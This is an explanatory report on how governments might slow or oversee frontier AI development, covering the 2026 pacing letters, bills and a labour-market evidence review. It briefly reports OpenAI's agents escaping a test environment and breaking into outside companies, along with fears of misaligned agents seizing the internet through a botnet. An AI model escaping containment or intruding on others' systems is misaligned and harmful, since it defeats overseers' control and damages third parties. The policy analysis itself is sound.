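# Slowing Frontier AI or Letting It Proceed Under Oversight: How Governments Can Respond to Rapid Progress

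## What governments can slow: training, internal use or release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States. Governments that find progress too fast have three broad responses. They can slow training, so that more capable models arrive later. They can leave training alone and restrict release, meaning who may use a finished model and when. Or they can allow both training and release but subject the companies to rules and inspection. Politicians and journalists often call any of these a "slowdown", which obscures important differences, because a model passes through several stages before customers see it, and limiting one stage can leave the others unaffected.

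### From the first training run to the customer

Pre-training is the first and largest training run in a model's development. The developer feeds vast amounts of text, code and images through a neural network on thousands of chips, for weeks or months, and adjusts the network until it predicts the material well. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions unreliably. The obvious way to slow this stage is to restrict computing power, because pre-training needs data centres, electricity and specialised chips, all of which a government can count, license or withhold.

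Later training makes the base model more useful. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. A company can repeat this process on the same base model and get a more capable product each time. A government that limited only the size of pre-training runs would therefore not restrict this source of progress.

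Testing overlaps with later training. The developer, sometimes with outside help, checks whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it does what its makers intend (alignment). Testing can hold a model back only if someone has the power to block it based on the results.

The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model, which may begin before any customer has access. Engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so this is the stage at which recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, takes place. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A government could require tests before staff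 may use a new model, cap the computing power used for research, or impose a waiting period before the model may help build its successors.

Release is the last stage. The developer either offers the model as a service, which it can monitor and withdraw, or publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. Release is the easiest stage for a government to observe, and the US government intervened at this stage in 2026. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI then had to hold back the full rollout of its GPT-5.6.

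### Pause, delay, pacing and staged release

A pause stops a specified activity, such as training above a certain size, until a set date or until a condition is met. A delay moves one event, usually a release, to a later date while the work behind it continues. Pacing means controlling how soon developers build models above a given capability, without stopping all work. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few trusted users first and to others later.

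On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). The public got the model thirteen days later, on 9 July, after what Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described as the first clearance of a US frontier model through a government access process. Limiting outside access does not by itself stop a company's staff from using the model in the meantime or training the next one.

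The bills before Congress in December 2026 differ in much the same way. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them:

- The draft SAFE AI Act reaches furthest back. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could make companies keep within bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model, and government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.
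- Under the MONITOR Act a developer would need approval to release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards, though it too would give the government power to block dangerous models.

Real bills mix the three responses, then. It still helps to keep them apart, since each can fail on its own.

### Two reasons for slowing, and why they pull apart

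People who want to slow AI mostly cite safety or jobs. Some fear that developers will lose control of their models, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse them. Others fear that automation will displace workers faster than they can find comparable new work.

If a government barred a developer from releasing a finished model for six months, workers elsewhere would have six more months before their employers could buy it. The delay would do much less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because the developer would already be running the model internally and might be using it to write code for its successor. Capping research computing instead would address that internal risk, but employers could keep automating work with the models they already have, and displacement could continue for years.

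Some remedies for job losses do not require delaying AI models, including all the measures for workers in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay accompanied two frameworks that Anthropic published in June 2026, one for regulating frontier AI and a separate one for dealing with job losses, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted. Amodei kept the same division. For safety, he proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold and a government power to block unsafe releases. For workers, he proposed better measurement of labour-market effects, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain staff and long-term income support, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

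### The pause that did not happen

The best-known call to stop came in March 2023, in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Cade Metz and Gregory Schmidt of The New York Times reported that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed, including Elon Musk.

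No government imposed the moratorium. The Biden administration chose lighter measures. It secured voluntary commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and in October it issued an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs.

Two weaknesses in the proposal help explain its cool reception. First, a laboratory or country that stopped alone stood to lose ground to those that did not, and nobody had a working way to check that all of them had stopped. Second, it was unclear what the six months were for. Amodei (2026) makes this second point in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, which is a reason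 to discount his hindsight a little. But it is fair to ask of any proposal for delay what anyone would do with the extra time.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatories.

A series of disclosures from AI companies themselves revived the question in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed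 test environment and broken into outside companies. Axios treats these three events as the trigger for the calls that followed. They also partly weakened both objections to the 2023 letter, because researchers now had misbehaving models to study and the people asking for a way to slow down included those with the most to lose from it.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wanted the option to exist in case progress outran their ability to understand or control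 the results. They appealed to the US government because each company and each country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, as was already the case in 2023.

Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They were a modest share of the workforce. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, in a tally reproduced by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

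Mowshowitz thinks so many people signed the letter because its drafters distinguished preparing to act from acting, and pacing development from pausing it. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's security problems, when many signatories meant extinction. An official could agree with the whole letter and still not know how much danger would justify using the tools, or who would decide.

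### Amodei's essay and the president's answer

In July the signatories had asked for the means to slow down. On 12 September Amodei went further, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July incident at OpenAI, which showed him what a badly aligned group of agents would try to do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from that incident and some milder ones elsewhere, and the 6 to 12 months is an informed guess. His essay lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, but neither of his reasons for changing his mind concerns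 jobs.

Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's, a continuing view of its models and training. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
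2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law, antitrust law above all, stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, by White, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei is sincere, but pointed out that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and argued that an industry should not design its own regulation.

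President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails". In May, he had declined to sign an early version of an executive order on AI because he feared it would hinder that lead, according to PBS. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said there should be no moratorium, though Amodei had not requested one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

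Sacks's reply has some force against step one, which Anthropic could and did take alone. It does not answer the argument for steps two and three, that a company slowing by itself loses its place to one that does not. Amodei holds that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead over China, while Trump assumes that it would. China's foreign ministry gave Trump some support when its spokesman accused US organisations of fearmongering and, White reports, said China had no plans to slow down. Still, Trump's objection was to slowing development, and his administration had already held back releases that summer.

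### Chronology, June to December 2026

- **2 June:** Trump signs an executive order encouraging, but not requiring, developers to give the government early access to new models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.
- **4 June:** Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- **26 June:** OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.
- **9 July:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.
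- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses the escape of its agents.
- **28 July:** Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **13 September:** Trump rejects a slowdown.
- **29 September:** Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
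- **By 4 October:** Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to lead federal AI efforts, as reported by Clark (2026), in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*.
- **November:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement.
- **Week of 4 December:** Members of Congress put forward the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills, and the Force gives frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

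## How new models reach the job market, and what the evidence shows

A new model eliminates jobs only after someone builds it into a product and employers buy that product, use it for tasks that people used to do, and decide they need fewer people. Delaying a release directly affects only the start of this process, so its effect on workers depends on how long the remaining steps take.

### From a finished model to a smaller payroll

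The step from model to product is the shortest. Even the government's review of GPT-5.6 added only thirteen days, and a company that already pays for a developer's service can often switch to the newest model by changing a setting.

Firms take years to adopt AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the Census Bureau estimates that only about 20% of US firms used AI by mid-2026. Other surveys give much higher figures, and *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares them. Much of the difference comes from whom each survey counts. Large firms adopt earlier, and a firm can count as a user even if few of its staff use AI. The figure for working hours is from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

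| Group | Share using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | about 20% |
| Employed people (household survey) | over 40% |
| Business customers of Ramp, an expenses company | over 50% |
| Employees, according to their executives | over 80% |
| All working hours (August) | 5.3% |

The last row probably matters most for jobs. Forty percent of workers use generative AI, but it assists with only about five percent of working hours. Most businesses that have adopted it either limit it to one or two parts of the business or use it widely but rarely.

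Saving time on tasks with AI does not by itself let a firm employ fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, and 85% of those who used chatbots reported spending the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had also taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. If a chatbot saves each of eight clerks an hour a day, the total equals one clerk's workday, but the firm can do without a clerk only after a manager reorganizes the work so that seven can do it. Firms had to make similar changes to benefit from personal computers. They spent heavily on them in the 1980s, and the measurable returns came in the late 1990s.

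The last step, from automated tasks to fewer workers, can be quick and hard to see. People leave firms every month, so a firm can shrink without layoffs by not replacing them. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's effect mostly in merged roles and in vacancies that firms never open. An employer might even stop hiring junior workers this year because it expects next year's model to do their work.

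These lags do not add up to one number, but they do show which employers a delay would affect. If a government holds a model back for six months, an employer that would have used it on the first day has to wait the full six months, while one that needs until 2029 to reorganise its offices is hardly affected. Employers of the second kind seem much more common so far, which limits what a short delay can do for jobs. As firms get faster at adopting new models, the same delay could help workers more.

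### What the Remote Labor Index measures

Models' inability to do the work has quickly become a weaker explanation for any slow adoption. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent passes a project if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

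With a score of 41.3%, a client who gave this agent 100 such projects would get about 41 good results and 59 bad ones, and would need someone able to tell them apart. Checking the results takes time and may require as much skill as the work itself. But the score could also understate the labour saved, because a professional directing the agent might fix many of the failures in an hour or two. For both reasons, 41.3% is not the share of remote workers whom AI can replace.

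A freelance project is also more clearly defined than a job, because it begins with a brief and ends with a delivery. The index does not cover other work that employees often have to do, which includes finding out what the customer wants, settling disagreements with colleagues and answering for the result the following year.

The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If AI halves the labour needed to make an animated video and customers respond by ordering twice as many, animators work as many hours as before. If orders stay the same, their hours fall by half. The index is the same in both cases. Software development is among the occupations where AI can do most, yet SIEPR found that online job postings for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to mid-2026.

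The best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. No employment figure has changed nearly that fast, so something other than capability must be determining how quickly AI affects employment for now. But the most detailed payroll data end in June 2026, five months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so they can't be used to judge which jobs agents this capable will affect.

### No general loss of jobs so far

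The latest official figures, released on 4 December 2026, show that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Labor Department also took 78,000 jobs off its counts for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. A bank economist quoted in Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) says the two are compatible because, with an ageing workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed.

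CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), the economist Guy Berger treats the fall as ordinary monthly noise and points out that the share of people of prime working age who have a job held steady at 80.7%. These totals don't isolate AI's effects, since they mix them with everything else that happened in the economy.

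A better test compares occupations. Economists call an occupation "exposed" when language models could do or speed up many of its tasks. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale, unemployment should have risen most among exposed workers. SIEPR found that between 2022 and 2026 it rose by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. An earlier study by the Budget Lab at Yale University checked whether the mix of occupations had shifted away from the jobs at greatest risk. The researchers reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, until about August 2025.

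Employers also report little effect on jobs. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5% of firms said AI had affected their headcount, with as many gains as losses. In December 2026, a task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, and the chipmaker Nvidia also concluded that current data do not show mass unemployment from AI, EconoTimes reported. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion, but independent researchers have reached it too.

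*AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, goes further and argues that any net effect on employment so far is probably positive. That claim is harder to support, because similar unemployment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations give reason to doubt large losses but aren't evidence of a gain.

### Young workers are the exception

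National totals can hide trouble in a small group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample follows the same set of firms up to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

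Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall was 15% in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

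The 19% reflects a fall in hiring, not a fifth of these young people losing their jobs. They left or lost jobs less often than before, and that drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as elsewhere. These records show little displacement in the strict sense of a person losing a job to automation, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from separate California data of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

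How people use AI seems to matter too. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its Claude models and whether they hand the task over or work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell where users mostly handed tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly worked with the model. The researchers regard this as their most direct evidence that AI is involved, though they call all their findings descriptive.

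Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, compares industries within each state instead of occupations. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares college subjects, rating each subject's exposure by the jobs its graduates had usually taken. According to the Census Bureau's September 2026 summary, initial employment for the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

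Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when the model was weak by later standards and few firms could have reorganised work around it. This timing complicates the explanation that AI caused the drop. Employers may have held back in anticipation, or something else may already have been reducing hiring.

Exposure to AI also predicts employment only roughly. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, and that workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the difference. Exposure measures what AI can do to an occupation's tasks, which gives no reason to expect this pattern.

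### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

The studies of young workers are limited because they measure whether AI could do the work, not whether the employer used it. In the Danish study, which does measure use, Humlum and Vestergaard linked answers from their survey to government records of everyone's monthly earnings and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that had not, before and after the technology arrived. They chose eleven occupations where effects should appear first, including software developers, customer support staff and office clerks.

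By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers found no difference in earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as the American researchers, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

The evidence conflicts most on whether chatbots are replacing young workers. If they were, the firms using them should have cut back most. But employment at American firms that bought business AI tools grew by 10% over the following two years, according to research that SIEPR cites. This finding is weaker than it looks, because firms that are already expanding may be more likely to buy new software.

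The studies may disagree partly because comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss some of its effects on hiring. A firm that has not bought any AI may still stop hiring because it expects to buy it, or because it is losing business to a competitor that has. The Danish records also end in 2024, when workers were mostly asking chatbots for help with drafts. Agents that complete whole projects came later, so a null result for chatbots is weak evidence about agents.

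The evidence on pay also conflicts. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with fewer young employees and little change in base pay. Part of the conflict may be only apparent, because pooling workers of all ages would hide a fall in employment among the youngest. In the Apollo paper, the loss was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. Since AI has spread fastest in technology and finance, something else may have been holding down low wages.

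### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make firms cautious, and new hires are the easiest expense to avoid. Two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT came out. Tucker's analysis attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy. But the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

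Over-hiring by technology firms is another possible explanation for the gap. They recruited heavily in the early 2020s and have cut back since. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that only about 10% of young graduates work in technology, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they exclude technology firms. They add that by November 2022 exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain the later fall.

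The Economic Policy Institute attributes the difficulty of finding a first job to a low hiring rate across the economy. When firms hire and fire few people, workers keep their jobs but few positions open up for newcomers. Remote work may add to the difficulty, because juniors learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes them less worth hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. Without any adjustment, young people's employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative drop is 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates, 15.2 after adjusting for remote work, and 9.1 after adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree. With all three adjustments together, it is 8.0 points, with a margin of error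 of about 11 points either way, so the true figure could be zero.

That drop may reflect a bad few years for graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case adjusting for education makes the estimate more accurate. But language models are good at the kind of written, teachable knowledge that a degree provides. If that is how AI reduces hiring, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. AI has probably contributed to young workers' difficulties, more plausibly since 2024 than before, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

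### Forecasts and company announcements

Forecasts of job losses go far beyond anything in these data. In the best known, Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US unemployment rate is 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, and roughly 10 million more would have to be unemployed for it to reach even 10%. Unemployment has fallen over the past year, so the early end of his timeline now looks wrong for the United States. The late end is 2030, and he made the prediction when the best agents could complete hardly any freelance projects.

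At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He forecast output, not jobs, but an effect that small would make mass displacement unlikely. His estimate depends on how many tasks AI can profitably take over, and progress since then suggests he assumed too few.

Amodei and Acemoglu disagree partly about what happens after a model is released. Someone who expects offices to absorb AI as slowly as they absorbed computers can accept every capability result and still forecast little change before the 2030s. Someone who expects agents to fit into existing jobs without any reorganisation will forecast job losses soon after a capable model goes on sale. In the second case, delaying a release would delay those losses by nearly as long.

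Company announcements fall somewhere between forecast and evidence. In February 2026 the technology executive Jack Dorsey laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half his staff, and attributed the cuts to AI. Executives have reasons to blame AI even when that is only partly true, because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. SIEPR notes that labour economists and some industry leaders are sceptical of such claims, and some of the cuts seem intended to free cash for spending on AI. Workers laid off to pay for data centres have lost their jobs because of the AI boom, but no model has taken over their work, and holding back the next release would not restore their jobs.

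## When slower automation helps workers, and which policies slow it

A government that expects AI to eliminate several million jobs can try to postpone the losses, so that all of them come a year or two later, or to spread them out, so that fewer come each year. People call both a delay, but they help workers in different ways, and a government can achieve one without the other.

### Postponing job losses or spreading them out

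Suppose a postponement means that an accountant loses her job to AI in 2029 instead of 2028. She keeps her salary for another year. But if nothing else has changed, she then competes with just as many people for just as few openings, and her search takes as long as it would have in 2028. Postponement helps her much more only if someone uses the extra year. She might save money or train for work that AI does badly, and the government might set up insurance to support her while she looks for a job.

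Spreading job losses over a longer period helps even workers who have not prepared for them. If the same number of accountants lose their jobs over four years instead of one, each competes with fewer other laid-off accountants when she starts looking for work.

A release delay alone postpones job losses without spreading them out. After the government's review of GPT-5.6, for instance, most employers got access late but all at once. To spread the losses out through release policy, a government would have to widen access slowly, for example to another quarter of employers each year. Even that would work only if firms were waiting for access, and most adopt AI so slowly that the losses are already spread out.

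A long delay in releasing a model could even concentrate job losses. During the delay, developers would keep improving the model and employers could plan their cuts. More jobs might then disappear in the first year after release than in any single year without the delay.

### The queue for new jobs

An example with invented numbers shows how spreading out job losses can help workers. Suppose AI eliminates N = 4 million jobs at an even pace over T years, and c = 1 million of the displaced workers can find comparable new work each year. This absorption rate is much smaller than total hiring because most new jobs go to people who would have been looking anyway. For scale, *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) cites figures showing that US employers laid off 6.9 million people who had held their jobs for at least three years between 2007 and 2009, or about 2.3 million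 a year.

If all 4 million jobs disappear within one year, 1 million of the workers find new jobs during that year and 3 million are still looking when it ends. The number looking then falls by 1 million a year and reaches zero at the end of year four. Plotted over time, it forms a triangle 3 million people high and four years long. The triangle's area is the total time people spend looking for work, which is 6 million person-years, or an average of a year and a half per displaced worker.

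The same reasoning works for other numbers. The queue peaks at N − cT people and lasts N/c years, so

total waiting = ½ × (N/c) × (N − cT) = N²/(2c) − NT/2

as long as T is no greater than N/c. If the losses take two years, total waiting falls to 4 million person-years. If they take four, each year's layoffs match the year's openings and nobody waits. Slowing automation beyond that point does nothing more for the queue.

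Spreading the losses over more years delays the gains from automation. When the losses take one year, the average job is automated after six months, and when they take four years, after two years. The 4 million jobs are therefore automated a year and a half later on average, so employers forgo 6 million job-years of automation. This equals the total time workers are spared waiting for new jobs. While there is a queue, people move into new jobs as fast as the economy can create them, so a worker's place in the queue determines when she starts her new job. If she keeps her old job a year longer, she waits one year less, and her employer automates one year later.

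Spreading automation out over time brings a net gain only if a year of unemployment costs more than automating a job gains in a year. Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 and an AI service can do the same work for $20,000. Automating the job saves the employer $40,000 a year, but the clerk loses $60,000 a year until he finds work, so spreading is worth it. If the AI also lets the firm serve customers it used to turn away, and the total gain comes to $90,000 a year, spreading costs more than it saves. A government might still choose it because the loss falls on one household, while the gain is divided among the firm's owners and customers, who may hardly notice a few dollars each.

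### How fast the economy can absorb people

The example assumes that jobs disappear evenly, that nobody retires or prepares, that every idle year does the same harm, and that slowing automation does not change how many jobs are eventually lost. Relaxing these assumptions changes the totals fairly predictably. If some displaced workers retire, the queue is shorter. If a second idle year hurts more than the first because savings have run out, spreading out the job losses helps more.

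The absorption rate matters most. This table gives total waiting, in millions of person-years, for the same 4 million jobs:

| Displaced workers absorbed per year | Losses over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 million | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 million | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the economy can absorb 4 million displaced workers a year, no queue forms, so there is no need to slow automation to prevent one. If it can absorb 2 million a year, spreading the job losses over four years instead of one avoids only 2 million person-years of waiting and still forgoes 6 million job-years of gains. Raising the absorption rate from 1 million to 2 million a year cuts waiting as much as spreading the losses over three years instead of one, without slowing automation. Nobody knows the real absorption rate for workers displaced by AI, and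 it surely differs between software developers and call-centre agents.

Spreading job losses over more years reduces total unemployment only to the extent that job seekers make it harder for each other to find work. The example also assumes that the number of openings is fixed, so each person who finds work leaves one fewer for the rest. If displaced workers instead needed two years on average to find a job, however many others were looking, 4 million of them would spend a total of 8 million person-years unemployed, whether they lost their jobs in one year or over ten.

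### What losing a job costs when unemployment is high

There is evidence that workers lose more earnings when they are laid off during periods of high unemployment. Davis and von Wachter used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or younger who had held a job for at least three years and lost it when a firm with 50 or more employees cut at least 30% of its workforce. Over the following twenty years, these men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both figures discount future losses at 5% a year. For someone earning $60,000, the losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

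Besides financial losses, Davis and von Wachter cite research linking job displacement to worse health and higher mortality among workers, and to lower educational achievement among their children. But they stress that many layoffs, perhaps most, do little financial harm. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011. Their finding of lasting damage applies to people who had settled into a job and lost it in a mass layoff.

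A correlation with unemployment doesn't prove that crowding is the cause, since recessions also hurt employers in other ways. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* offers an explanation that involves crowding. When unemployment is high, employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards, so someone who would otherwise have returned to similar work has to take a worse job. The same mechanism harms people who enter the labour market in a recession, so it is relevant to the young workers whose hiring has fallen since 2022. Standard models of job search do much worse, and even the best of those that Davis and von Wachter tested predicted less than a quarter of the losses they observed.

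In the sudden version of the example, 3 million more people would be out of work at the peak, which would raise US unemployment from 4.0% to about 5.7%. Reaching 8% would take roughly 7 million, so even losing 4 million jobs in a single year would leave the national rate in the range where displacement costs workers less. But AI would probably affect some occupations and cities much more than others, and an office clerk could face a labour market as bad as that of a deep recession while the national rate looked tolerable. The records cover men with steady jobs, so they can't show what happens to women or to recent graduates who never get hired.

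### Economic models of the pace of automation

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) asked whether governments should slow a technology that makes everyone better off in the long run. In their model, a machine becomes able to do certain jobs and gets cheaper every year. Pay in those jobs falls with the price of the machine, while pay everywhere else rises. Workers leave the affected jobs for better ones at a constant rate, which represents the time it takes to find an opening or learn new skills. Nobody in the model is unemployed, so the harm comes from low pay before workers can leave. Gradual change helps because more of them have left by the time pay falls far.

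The best policy in this setting is a temporary tax on using the technology. The optimal rate in any year is a sum over all groups of workers, in which each group contributes

(the group's total wages ÷ spending on the technology) × (how much more a dollar is worth to the group than to the average person) × (the percentage fall in its pay when use of the technology rises by 1%).

Suppose total wages in the automated jobs are twice what firms spend on the technology, a dollar is worth 10% more to these workers than to the average person, and their pay falls by 0.4% for each 1% rise in the technology's use. These workers then add 2 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 8%, to the sum that sets the tax. As workers leave the affected jobs, the total wages in the formula shrink and the tax falls towards zero.

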